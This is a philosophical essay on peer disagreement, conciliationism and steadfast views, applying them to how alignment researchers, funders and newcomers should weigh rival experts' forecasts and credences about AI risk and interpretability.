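In simple cases, it is easy to judge how reliable someone is without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. If a friend gets a different answer to a long multiplication, you can go by her training and her record with sums, which you can assess without knowing the right answer. Philosophers call the requirement to set the disputed reasoning aside Independence. Christensen explains in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that it is meant to stop people from dismissing critics simply for disagreeing.

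Elga's harder case concerns two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has what looks to her like evidence that Beth judges such matters badly, and she doesn't count Beth as a peer.

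A natural objection is that Ann is using her own views to judge Beth's, and that she should instead treat all the connected questions as one large question and set it aside. Elga replies that this would leave her too little to judge Beth by. Ann might admire Beth's mathematics, but her own ethical outlook bears on whether mathematical ability goes with good ethical judgment, so she would have to set that question aside too. Once she has set so much aside, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. The equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as your own, therefore doesn't tell her to suspend judgment.

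This reply blocks the objection but changes the conclusion. Ann began with a low opinion of Beth's reliability and now has no opinion of it. Sherman argues that being unable to rate someone doesn't show that her judgment is worse than yours, and that it is at least as plausible to presume people are peers until there is evidence that they aren't. He would have Ann ask what misled Beth but not Ann. If Ann has no answer, she has no good reason to think the mistake isn't her own.

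Another of Elga's arguments counts against the low rating. He holds that you can't discover that you are a better judge of horse races than a friend by listing your disagreements and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. Ann's low opinion of Beth comes from such a list. Elga could answer that the friends at the races regarded each other as equals to begin with, whereas Ann and Beth never did. But that would justify Ann in not rating Beth at all, rather than in rating her low.

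Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues that Ann need not change her view if she has no rating. The deeper a disagreement goes, the less common ground you have for judging the other person, and so the less reason you have to think her a peer. Disagreement with a friend who shares all your moral views except on abortion should trouble you a good deal, but disagreement with a homicidal sociopath who rejects all of them should not.

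Vavova defends a rule on which you have to revise your belief only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as reliable as you. She rejects a stricter rule, which requires you to revise it unless you have good independent reason to think you are more reliable. She imagines a critic who disputes everything you believe. You would then have no independent reasons of any kind, so the stricter rule would make you give up all your beliefs. This is a good objection to the stricter rule as a universal principle, but it is less useful for deciding how to treat a colleague who disagrees with you about a few questions and agrees with you about thousands.

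### Whether researchers may dismiss rival schools

Field's survey of people in machine learning found that views about AI risk also come in clusters. Suppose one alignment researcher thinks that we can learn little from current experiments about far more capable systems, that such systems will have goals of their own, and that they will hide those goals from the people who train them. Her colleague rejects all three claims. They also disagree about whether making models debate each other will help people oversee a much more capable system. She may reason, as Ann did, that because he was wrong about three connected questions, he is probably wrong about this one.

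Her reasoning is flawed because the three disagreements may be one. Someone who thinks today's systems are a good guide to later ones, and who sees little sign of hidden goals today, will tend to reject the other two claims as well. If her colleague reached his views this way, he has made at most one mistake, which she has counted three times.

The two researchers also have far more common ground than Ann and Beth. They can read the same experiments, check the same code, and often agree on whether a model deceived its overseer in a particular test. Even in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the disagreement was much wider, both sides gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people at most work by 2100. So a researcher usually agrees with a rival on enough to judge his competence on narrower questions. They agree on less when it comes to the main crux, how much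 present systems reveal about future ones, because they dispute what counts as evidence for it. She may well be unable to rate him on that question, but she can't infer from this that he is unreliable.

Elga denies that his view encourages people to ignore their critics. He says everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and people should generally defer to one another more than they do. In practice, though, he would have them defer most to advisers who already share their views on related matters. This is risky advice in a field where researchers pick up many of their views from colleagues. Someone who follows it may hear her teachers' opinions repeated by their other students and take this as confirmation.

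A funder can make little use of Elga's argument. Ann can discount Beth because Ann has her own answers to compare with Beth's, but a trustee with no opinion about deception or debate has nothing to compare with an adviser's answers. If she discounts one adviser for belonging to the wrong school, she has probably taken her idea of the right school from another adviser. A newcomer starts in the same position but forms opinions as he learns, so he can judge the rival schools most neutrally in his first months, when he knows least.

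### What forecasting records show

Ann and Beth have no agreed way to find out which of them is right. People who forecast AI progress sometimes have one, so their records are an obvious place to look for neutral evidence of reliability. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned in 2022 to four AI results that later occurred.

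| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

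Both groups expected too little, but the experts did better on all four. They had assigned two to four times as much probability to each actual result as the other group had. If the four results were independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. However, all four largely reflect the same development, the rapid improvement of large language models, so the weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single result.

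The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. Both they and the superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

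Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserve most trust, but it found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long-term dangers. The comparison used only 38 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. For now, neither the worried nor the sceptical can use the tournament to claim that the better forecasters are on their side.

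More recently, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

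The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored his own among them, but he is open about his worst misses.

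Some other forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than that 40%. But the same group underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, so a good record on one AI benchmark doesn't guarantee a good forecast even on another.

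### From capabilities to alignment

If some people are better than others at predicting what AI will be able to do, they are epistemic superiors on how fast test scores will rise, which forecasters can often predict well by extending a trend. They are not necessarily superiors on whether a much more capable system will hide its goals, or whether debate or interpretability would reveal those goals, because nobody has yet built such a system and there are no past cases to extend. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the general difficulty that forecasters of existential risk learn slowly whether they were right and have few good short-range substitutes for the long-range outcomes.

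Someone who correctly predicts rapid progress can expect either easy alignment or a catastrophe. Timelines explained little of the variation in the summit attendees' risk estimates. The forecasting records count against sceptics who thought the danger remote mainly because progress would be slow, but not against Alex Turner's doubts about AI takeover, which rested on how well language models interpret requests.

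Forecasts about alignment research would be more useful for judging alignment researchers. Before an experiment begins, a funder could ask two advisers to predict whether training a model out of one kind of deception will also reduce another kind, or how often a monitor will catch a model's attempts to sabotage its task. Such questions can resolve within months, though they concern present systems and cannot settle what will happen with much more capable ones. If today's models repeatedly surprise an adviser, that is some evidence that he misunderstands them, which matters most if his case for an agenda rests on how they behave.

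Better general records should also become available. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine what the most accurate forecasters on its expert panel believe about other topics. Funders who have to allocate money before then will need to rate their advisers using the evidence they have.

### A procedure for rating someone

A researcher can use the following steps to compare a rival with herself. A funder or newcomer can use them to compare two advisers.

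1. Divide the dispute into questions narrow enough for one kind of knowledge to matter most. "Should we fund debate?" might become whether debate helps judges reach true answers with current models, whether that would continue with much more capable models, and whether developers would adopt the method.
2. For each question, write down what would make someone reliable before looking at who gives which answer. For the debate experiments, this might be experience of running similar studies, and for adoption by developers, knowledge of how AI companies make decisions.
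3. Compare the two people on those points. Look for resolved predictions on questions of the same kind, and note any stake that either has in the answer. For an outsider, credentials and other experts' opinions are further evidence.
4. Cross out any criticism that assumes the disputed answer. If several remaining criticisms follow from one underlying assumption, count them as one, and cross that out too if it is part of the dispute.
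5. Ask who would more probably be mistaken if the two disagreed, and record "peer", "superior", "inferior" or "unknown" for that question alone. "Unknown" should not quietly become "inferior". If the two people share most of their evidence and methods, it is reasonable to treat an unknown as a rough peer. If they disagree even about what would count as evidence, Vavova's argument gives a researcher some reason to hold her position, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer either adviser.

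## The case for moving towards those who disagree

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a case in which you and four friends finish dinner, add a 20% tip and agree to split the bill evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes equally confident that it is $45. In the years you have both been doing this, you have usually agreed, and when you haven't, she has been right as often as you have. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or has had more wine than the other. Christensen argues that you should now be much less confident in $43, and that you should probably think the two answers about equally likely.

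Conciliationism is the view that learning that a peer disagrees with you should move your credence substantially towards theirs. Its strongest form is the equal weight view. Opponents hold steadfast views, which allow you to keep your credence unchanged in some cases.

Finding out that someone disagrees can be reason to become much less confident, even for a person who is usually right. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) gives an example in which two people check the same work. They both get the right answer 80% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases they disagree, and each is right in half of those. Before they compare answers, each can be 85% confident of being right. Once they find that they disagree, only the last 10% of cases are relevant, so each should be 50% confident. The 85% already allowed for the possibility of disagreement,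 so each should lower it only on meeting actual disagreement, not on imagining a clever critic.

### The premises

Justin breaks conciliationism down into four claims:

1. Peerhood: you and the other person are peers on the question.
2. Independence: your reasons for discounting her opinion may not rest on the reasoning that is in dispute.
3. Equal weight: when you actually disagree with a peer, you should give her belief the same weight as your own.
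4. First-order import: evidence that you may have reasoned badly about a question should change your belief about the question itself.

In the restaurant example, a long record of shared bills supports the claim that the diners are peers. Alignment researchers seldom have such a record, so when they disagree, the premise that they are peers is often the one most open to doubt. The other three premises concern what follows once two people are peers.

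### Why you can't start from your own answer

Independence is hard to apply to yourself, even if you accept it in general, because your own calculation that the share is $43 seems to show that your friend slipped up and that you can trust her less than usual tonight. Christensen agrees that her answer is evidence that she made a mistake, but it is equally evidence that you did. If your watch reads 4:10 and a friend's watch, of the same make and age, reads 4:20, you can't tell which is wrong just because you're wearing one of them.

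Christensen argues that the same is true of your reasoning, even though it is part of you and a watch isn't. He gives the example of two weather forecasters with equally good records. Before looking at the data, each would say that if one of them put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, they would be equally likely to have made the mistake. Each would say this knowing that she would find the argument for her own figure convincing. When they do disagree, she already expected to find her argument convincing, so this gives her no reason to revise her earlier judgment that either could equally well be mistaken.

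Independence still allows you to discount someone's opinion. If a father insists that his son is the best violinist in the school, you can give his opinion less weight because parents tend to overrate their children. You know this without having to judge how well his son plays.

A peer who denies something obvious is a harder case. If your friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you should hardly change your answer. Yet your reason seems to be that $450 can't be right, which is exactly what she disputes. Christensen answers that you have made a simple check, that no share can exceed the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. You have no sign that she made it. Because this concerns how each of you reasoned, you can appeal to it without assuming that your answer is correct.

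High confidence isn't enough without such a fact. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which you add three numbers printed on a ticket to find its entry in the draw. You add up your friend's numbers and find that she has lost, as you were almost certain she would. Then she adds them up and says she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a lot, because the long odds against her ticket don't make your addition any more reliable than hers.

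Elga adds that finding the other person's answer insane gives you a reason to favour your own only if the reaction is one-sided. If each of you is equally appalled by the other's answer, and each has had to back down in about half of such disputes, you are again equally likely to be right. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, members of either group could have found the other's estimate absurd. That reaction alone gave neither group a reason to dismiss the other, and they had no test as simple as comparing a share of a bill with the total.

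Kelly has pressed the objection with cases of historical denial, and Justin offers a milder case in which Rory's colleague Max, who normally knows as much about history as she does, tells her that the Black Death never happened. Rory wants to dismiss him because the evidence against his claim is overwhelming, but dismissing him for that reason seems to violate Independence. Christensen responds to such cases by arguing that there are better explanations than an honest mistake. For example, Max may be joking or may have lost a bet.

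Justin prefers to narrow the principle, so that Rory sets aside only the reasons that the disagreement puts in question. She and Max are peers about common historical knowledge, so she must set that aside, but she may rely on a detailed article she has just read. Justin admits that this leaves a gap, since Max might have read the same article. Christensen's explanation doesn't have this gap and also fits how people react to a sane friend who says something mad.

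### What happens if you favour yourself

Someone could accept Independence and still think her own opinion deserves a little extra weight because it is hers. Elga uses the bootstrapping argument against this view.

Suppose you regard a colleague as a peer but are entitled to be 70% sure that you are right whenever the two of you disagree. After ten disputes, you should expect to have been right in seven, even without any outside check on who was right. If the disputes are independent, you can be about 85% confident that you were right in more than half of them, and only about 5% confident that she was. After a hundred disputes, you would be practically certain that you are the better judge.

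Yet all you have done is disagree a hundred times. Your colleague is entitled to the same extra confidence, so she also expects to win seven of the first ten disputes, and together you expect fourteen wins from ten disputes. Any figure above 50% leads to the same absurdity, though it takes more disputes if the figure is close to 50%.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, accepts that Elga's argument defeats a blanket policy of favouring yourself. His own view has no such policy, because he thinks how confident you should be in each dispute depends partly on who has in fact judged the evidence better. He also thinks Elga's argument would rule out some reasonable judgements about who is a peer. For example, a man might strike you as your equal at the first meeting of a seminar. Over the term you often disagree, and his arguments seem flimsy and his answers to objections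 weak, so by the end you no longer regard him as a peer. Kelly thinks this can be reasonable, even though your only evidence is his performance in your disagreements.

A conciliationist can accept part of this. You can often tell that someone has ignored an objection or contradicted himself without knowing who is right, and she can let you trust his judgment less for that, but not simply for reaching the wrong conclusions.

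Another of Kelly's objections is harder to answer. Elga lets Ann discount Beth's opinion because they disagree on many related questions. But if Ann had first discovered all the moral questions on which they agree, she would have rated Beth a peer, and the ban on bootstrapping would have stopped her from using their later disagreements to lower that rating. What Ann should believe would then depend on the order in which she learned Beth's opinions, which can't be right. The best reply for conciliationists is probably to keep the bootstrapping argument and accept that Ann can't dismiss Beth so easily. That makes conciliationism more demanding, since people with opposed outlooks would have to take each other's opinions more seriously.

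### From doubting yourself to changing your credence

A peer's disagreement is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your thinking is rather than about the question itself. Some philosophers doubt that it should affect your answer. They might say that if the bill really does come to $43 each, you should believe that it does, whatever your friend thinks.

Christensen replies with the case of a doctor who has just worked out a dose when she learns that she has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. Even if she is in the other 1% and the dose is correct, she can't tell, so she can't reasonably be confident in it. She must ask someone to check it before she treats the patient. A peer's disagreement is usually much weaker evidence of error, but it is evidence of the same kind.

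In another medical case, you and a fellow doctor must choose between diagnoses A and B. You give A 65% and B 35%, and she gives the reverse. If you know that she is slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, which means you have moved more than halfway towards her view. It would then be strange to move much less than halfway if she were exactly as reliable as you.

You and your colleague may both be reasonable, even though you care more about a diagnosis's simplicity and she cares more about its fit with the data. But Christensen asks you to suppose that the treatment for A is excruciating. You could hardly justify prescribing it by telling her that her 35% is as well supported as your 65%, but you happen to favour 65%. If you think her way of weighing evidence leads to the truth as often as yours, you have no reason to expect yours to be right this time. Sceptics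 and worried experts on AI risk may likewise both be reasonable, though they start from different pictures of how the world usually changes. A researcher who calls a rival's starting point equally reasonable but leaves her own estimate unchanged is in a position similar to yours.

### Two researchers and interpretability

Rosa and Henrik disagree about whether interpretability will be able to verify a model's aims before developers build systems that could take over. Rosa's credence is 0.6 and Henrik's is 0.2. If they are peers on this question and have shared their evidence, each should move to about 0.4, which means Rosa should no longer think that interpretability will probably succeed.

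Rosa should move even if Henrik refuses to, but only once. Although they still disagree when she reaches 0.4, she needn't go on to 0.3, then 0.25, until she has adopted his view. As Elga (2010) explains in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, Rosa already took Henrik's opinion into account when she moved to 0.4, so hearing him repeat it tells her nothing new.

In practice, Rosa and Henrik may be peers on only part of the question. Rosa's 0.6 might combine an 80% chance that interpretability will reliably reveal the aims of models like today's with a 75% chance that, if it does, it will also work on far more capable models in time. Henrik's 0.2 might combine 50% and 40%. They can judge each other's work on present models well enough, but neither can say how reliable the other is about future ones. If they split the difference only on present models, both move to 65% for that part, so Rosa's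 overall credence falls to about 0.49 and Henrik's rises to 0.26. The gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.23, and the rest comes from their disagreement about far more capable models.

If they were peers on both parts and averaged each, they would end up at 0.37 instead of 0.4. The difference is small here, but people who want to average their opinions have to decide what to average.

None of this changes the results of Rosa's experiments or the quality of her arguments. Her inside view, based on her own assessment of the arguments, can remain 0.6, while her all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account, becomes 0.4. She should report both, because a funder who hears only "0.4" from Rosa and then "0.2" from Henrik will count Henrik's opinion twice.

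Rosa doesn't need to change her job either. A 40% chance of success may be ample reason to work on interpretability, especially if she is good at it. *No Hope for Conciliationism* (Dixon, 2024) discusses the philosopher Fleisher's proposal that researchers can "endorse" a theory, committing to develop and defend it without believing it. Fleisher argues that a field tends to make more progress when its members pursue different theories and don't give up at the first objection. Rosa can advocate for interpretability in this sense, as long as she gives her actual credence when a foundation asks for advice.

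The conclusion applies most directly to people like Rosa and Henrik, who already have a view. A trustee with no estimate of her own has nothing to revise, but if she has good reason to rate the two as equals, similar reasoning would put her near 0.4 too. A newcomer who has read for a month and reached 0.7 is probably not yet a peer of either, so should move most of the way towards their estimates.

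### Whether you can still have opinions

The best-known complaint about the equal weight view is what Elga calls the problem of spinelessness. Your peers hold a wide range of positions on any contested subject. If you must give each peer's view as much weight as your own, it seems you will have to suspend judgment on nearly everything people argue about.

Elga replies that you have fewer peers than you think, because you believe many of your opponents are also wrong about related questions. But that defence relies on deferring mainly to people who already think as you do.

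Conciliating rarely leaves you with no opinion. Someone who gives interpretability a 40% chance has a definite view and can plan around it. A summit attendee who regarded most of the others as peers could hardly have justified keeping a risk estimate of 5% or 95%, but the group's median of 25% is also an opinion, and an alarming one. Conciliationism mostly rules out estimates near 0% or 100%, which few people are entitled to hold when able colleagues disagree that much.

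A related worry is that your own thinking will hardly count, since your careful judgment seems to deserve only a hundredth of the weight if 99 peers have considered the same question. Elga accepts this. He points out that you would abandon your answer to an arithmetic problem if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all agreed on a different one. But his reply assumes that they worked independently, and alignment researchers generally haven't. When people have read the same essays, their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

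### Disagreement about conciliationism

Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism itself, and those who reject it seem no less able than those who defend it. A conciliationist should therefore become less confident in the view. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* considers the reply that anyone who rejects such good arguments must have a blind spot about this one subject. But that reply uses one side of the dispute to discredit the other, which breaks Independence. In an interview with 3:16AM, Christensen said he was less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but he suspected he was still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

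A view can be true even when the available evidence points the other way, so lower confidence in it is not a contradiction. In a 2010 chapter, Elga identifies a more serious problem. He imagines *Consumer Reports* recommending toaster X while also telling readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends toaster Y. Nobody could take all of that advice. Similarly, someone who conciliates about everything has a method for forming beliefs that sometimes requires her to switch to a different method. Elga concludes that fully general conciliationism is incoherent.

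Elga's solution is to conciliate about most subjects but not about how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental method needs one. *Consumer Reports*, for example, can judge other products strictly, but it can't consistently rate a rival magazine above itself. Elga's reply gives conciliationists a consistent version of their view, so the problem is no reason to become stubborn about everything else. It doesn't show that conciliationism is true, since a completely stubborn person is consistent too.

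Christensen (2013) works through what happens without the exception in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*. Connie is 99% confident in conciliationism until she meets Steadman, a peer who is equally confident in a steadfast view. She moves to 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she compromises between the two recommendations and moves to about 75%. Being more confident in conciliationism then implies that she should have moved further towards Steadman's view, so she drops to about 62%.

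Connie's adjustments do eventually settle. If we round her starting credence up to 1 and call her final credence c, then c = 0.5c + 1(1 − c), which gives c = 2/3. But her reasoning is still odd, because the more likely she thinks conciliationism is to be true, the less credence she is supposed to give it. Christensen traces the oddity to the rule for compromising between recommendations, since conciliationism alone would have left her at 50%.

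Dixon objects to all such defences of conciliationism. He argues that by a conciliationist's own standards, a defence of her view succeeds only if her peers don't dispute its premises, and philosophers dispute nearly everything. For example, Christensen and others have rejected Elga's argument for his exception. A conciliationist should then suspend judgment about that exception too, and almost certainly about any other defence she tries. Dixon concludes that she should give up conciliationism, though he grants that his challenge doesn't show it to be false. He makes a strong case that conciliationists can't be sure of their view while the dispute continues, but he doesn't show that you should stay confident in $43 when your friend says $45.

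Justin replies that Dixon treats belief as all-or-nothing, so that disagreement between peers leads to suspended judgment. If belief comes in degrees, the result depends on how opinion is divided. If eight of ten peers gave conciliationism a credence of 0.8 and the other two gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.66, and all ten could adopt that credence and still favour conciliationism. This shows that conciliationism need not undermine itself, but Justin doesn't show that philosophers' opinions are divided so favourably. He also leaves open whether higher-order evidence should change our beliefs at all, and argues only that if it should, conciliationism probably follows.

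For Rosa, these doubts make a limited difference. Suppose she has a credence of 2/3 in conciliationism, which would move her to 0.4, and 1/3 in a steadfast view, which would keep her at 0.6. The weighted average is about 0.47. Henrik, with the same doubts, would move to about 0.33, leaving only a third of their original disagreement. A credence of 0.47 violates the equal weight view, but someone who doesn't know which rule is correct still has to choose a credence. Rosa can go on thinking that interpretability will probably succeed only if she finds the steadfast view more likely than conciliationism.

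## The case for keeping one's own view

Rosa gives interpretability a 60% chance of verifying a model's aims before developers build systems that could take over, and Henrik gives it 20%. Conciliationists think she should move her estimate a long way towards his. Philosophers who defend steadfast views think she may sometimes keep her own. Their arguments differ a good deal, and most would support keeping her view on some questions about alignment but not others.

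### When the evidence favours one side

In his 2006 paper, Kelly argued that a peer's disagreement gives you no reason to change your mind if you have weighed the evidence correctly. The person who misread the evidence is the one who should change their mind. Philosophers call this the right reasons view. Kelly points out that two equally skilled chess players don't draw every game, so Rosa can consistently think that Henrik is her equal and that he is wrong on this question.

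Kelly defends the view with a story about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that divides philosophers into one-boxers and two-boxers. If a tyrant persecuted the one-boxers until none were left, everyone would agree, but the case for two-boxing would be no stronger. Kelly then imagines a world with no tyrant, where everyone who studies the puzzle finds the one-boxers' arguments more convincing. A student there has the same arguments as a student in our world, so he doubts that she should reach a different conclusion. But if many able people independently judged one side's arguments stronger, that is some evidence that they are, whereas the tyrant's consensus reflects nobody's judgment of the arguments.

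He also worries about double counting. Suppose Henrik's doubts rest on failed experiments that Rosa has already taken into account. If she treats his doubts as a further reason, she seems to count the experiments twice. Similarly, an insurer charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly, but if it knew exactly how one teenager drove, it could ignore her age. The analogy is imperfect because Rosa, unlike this insurer, may have misread the facts, and Henrik's opinion is evidence about whether she has.

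Kelly later accepted something like this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher‐Order Evidence* he imagines that you have proved a famous mathematical conjecture. You show the proof to your colleagues separately, and each tells you it is flawed. The proof is sound, but you would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. Even the first colleague's verdict must count for something, since otherwise you could hear every verdict without becoming any less certain.

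Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, is that you should count both the original evidence and people's opinions about it. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.2 and 0.8, and the evidence actually supports 0.2. The equal weight view would put both at 0.5. Kelly thinks both should end up between 0.2 and 0.5, because the evidence still matters after people have formed opinions about it.

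He adds that splitting the difference can make it too easy to reach a reasonable belief. If the evidence supports a credence of only 0.3, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, they will settle on 0.8. It would be odd if 0.8 became reasonable just because two people who had made similar mistakes happened to meet.

Conciliationists can reply with a distinction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between responding reasonably to new information and ending up with a reasonable belief. A man with five pets hears a bump in the night and decides, for no good reason, that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. He responded sensibly to the search, but his belief is still unreasonable. The two peers may likewise have responded properly to each other and still be wrong to hold 0.8. Kelly objects that two people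 could then have the same evidence and the same credence while only one of them was reasonable. That is awkward, but people often hold the same belief for better or worse reasons.

A more serious problem for Kelly is that you can't always tell whether you read the evidence correctly. He argues that someone who recognises what the evidence supports has better grounds for trusting her reading than someone who only thinks she recognises it. But he concedes that good and bad reasoning can feel the same. If Rosa claims to have read the evidence better, Henrik can claim the same just as sincerely. Kelly may be right about what Rosa ought to believe, but she will find his advice hard to follow.

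The total evidence view differs more from the equal weight view when the evidence is stronger. Suppose Rosa reruns a well-known experiment and finds that a coding error produced the result. She should barely change her mind if one colleague looks at the same code and still believes the result. The main crux is whether interpretability will work on far more capable systems, and evidence about that is much thinner because nobody has such systems to test. Even Kelly would give other people's opinions considerable weight there, provided they reached them independently, so his later view gives Rosa the least reason to keep her own opinion on that question.

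### Beliefs that start out well justified

You wouldn't give up your belief that 3 + 3 = 6 because a friend denied it. Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, argues that how much you should revise a belief when a peer disagrees depends on how well justified it was to begin with. You also have what Lackey calls personal information, meaning that you know more about how your own mind is working than about your friend's. For instance, you can be sure that you aren't joking or drunk, but not as sure that your friend isn't. If your belief was highly justified, this information can give you reason to favor it over your friend's.

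Some invented numbers show when personal information matters. Suppose you and a friend each have a one-in-a-million chance of honestly getting 3 + 3 wrong, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that she is joking or unwell. If she says the answer is 7, the problem is about a thousand times more likely to be hers than yours. Now suppose you disagree about whether debate will still help people oversee far more capable models, and each of you has a 30% chance of being wrong. The small chance that she is joking or unwell now makes almost no difference, so the mistake is about as likely to be yours as hers.

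A conciliationist can accept both results. You can know that you are sober without relying on your answer to the sum, so using that knowledge doesn't violate Independence. Lackey's most convincing examples therefore don't show that a belief's being well justified is itself a reason to revise it less when someone disagrees.

Besong's *Disagreeing with Confidence* raises a different objection to Lackey's view. Everyone has personal information in every dispute, so on the most natural reading of the view, this information would always break the tie for someone whose belief was highly justified. That person could then be dogmatic towards peers in a whole class of disputes. Lackey could avoid this by saying that personal information matters only where honest mistakes are rare, but they are common in alignment.

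Lackey (2010) argues in *What should we do when we disagree?* that both usual positions go wrong when more than two people are involved. Steadfast philosophers can't easily explain why you should eventually give way to many independent dissenters. Conciliationists, she thinks, give one dissenter too much weight when many other peers agree with you. The second complaint doesn't seem to apply to conciliationists who weight every peer equally. If nine peers hold 0.8 and a tenth holds 0.2, the average is 0.74, only six percentage points lower than it would be without the dissenter.

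Few claims about advanced AI are nearly as certain as 3 + 3 = 6. Researchers can be that sure of some narrow facts, such as what a model wrote in a particular test, but they usually agree about those facts and disagree about what the facts mean.

### Insight that you can't put into words

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen disagreed with David Lewis about free will, though he greatly admired Lewis's ability and each knew the other's arguments. Van Inwagen suggested that he might have some insight that he couldn't communicate to Lewis. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* explains the general argument, which is that peers share most but not all of their evidence, because each has intuitions that she can't pass on.

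But Lewis presumably had intuitions of his own. Kelly's example of a close horse race shows why this matters. Two people with equally good eyesight watch from equally good positions, and horse A looks like the winner to one of them and horse B to the other. Neither can show the other what she saw, but once both have reported it, their combined evidence favours neither horse. So private evidence entitles you to keep your view only if you have reason to think your evidence is better than the other person's.

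An experienced alignment researcher may have something similar. After years of training models, Rosa might feel that a proposed experiment won't work without being able to say why. This could well be knowledge, and other people can check whether it is reliable, which they can't do with van Inwagen's insight. She can write down which of the next 20 experiments she expects to succeed and ask Henrik to do the same. If she is right much more often, he and funders have a reason to trust her feel for experiments. She would then be his epistemic superior on such questions, so she would no longer need an argument for keeping her view when a peer disagrees. If she has never kept a record, she may be remembering only the hunches that turned out to be right.

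Her feel for experiments is also limited to the kind of system she learned it on. Rosa's 60% combined an 80% chance of success on models like today's with a 75% chance that this would carry over to far more capable ones in time. If she has a good record, she may be entitled to keep the 80%, although Henrik says 50%. But none of her experiments involved a system that could take over, so they give her much less reason to keep the 75% when Henrik says 40%. If she kept her first estimate and averaged the second with Henrik's, her overall credence would fall to 46%.

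Rosa might answer that she has seen which methods still work when models get larger. That experience should count for something when she predicts the next generation of models. But the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about whether such experience is much of a guide to systems that could deceive or overpower their developers.

### Seeing things from your own standpoint

The philosopher David Enoch argues that you have to use your own judgment even to decide how reliable you and other people are, so you can't compare yourself with others neutrally, as you could compare Christensen's two watches. Croce describes a related argument from self-trust, that if you may reasonably trust your own careful judgment of the evidence, you may also stick to it when a peer disagrees.

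Cohen replies in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* (2013) that the fact that an opinion is mine can't make it reasonable, just as the fact that an action is mine can't make it right. Enoch is right that Rosa has only her own judgment to use, but she also uses it when she decides that her doctor knows better than she does. She can therefore rely on her own judgment and still conclude that Henrik is as likely to be right as she is. Taken alone, the appeal to self-trust would also defend a stubborn beginner's view as well as an expert's, which is a reason to be wary of it.

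### Whether the evidence allows several answers

When a jury divides over a difficult case, all the jurors may still be reasonable. Permissivists hold that one body of evidence can support several rational credences. Their opponents accept the uniqueness thesis, on which it supports exactly one. Kelly, who rejects the thesis, gives an example in which your credence is 0.7 and you already think a slightly lower one would also be reasonable. You then learn that someone with the same evidence holds that lower credence. It is hard to see why you should have to change yours.

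In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that people can't knowingly continue to disagree if they start from the same probabilities, update them by the standard rule and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Kelly points out that people who start from the same probabilities already agree on what any piece of evidence would show. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk started from different assumptions about how the world changes, so the theorem doesn't show that either was irrational.

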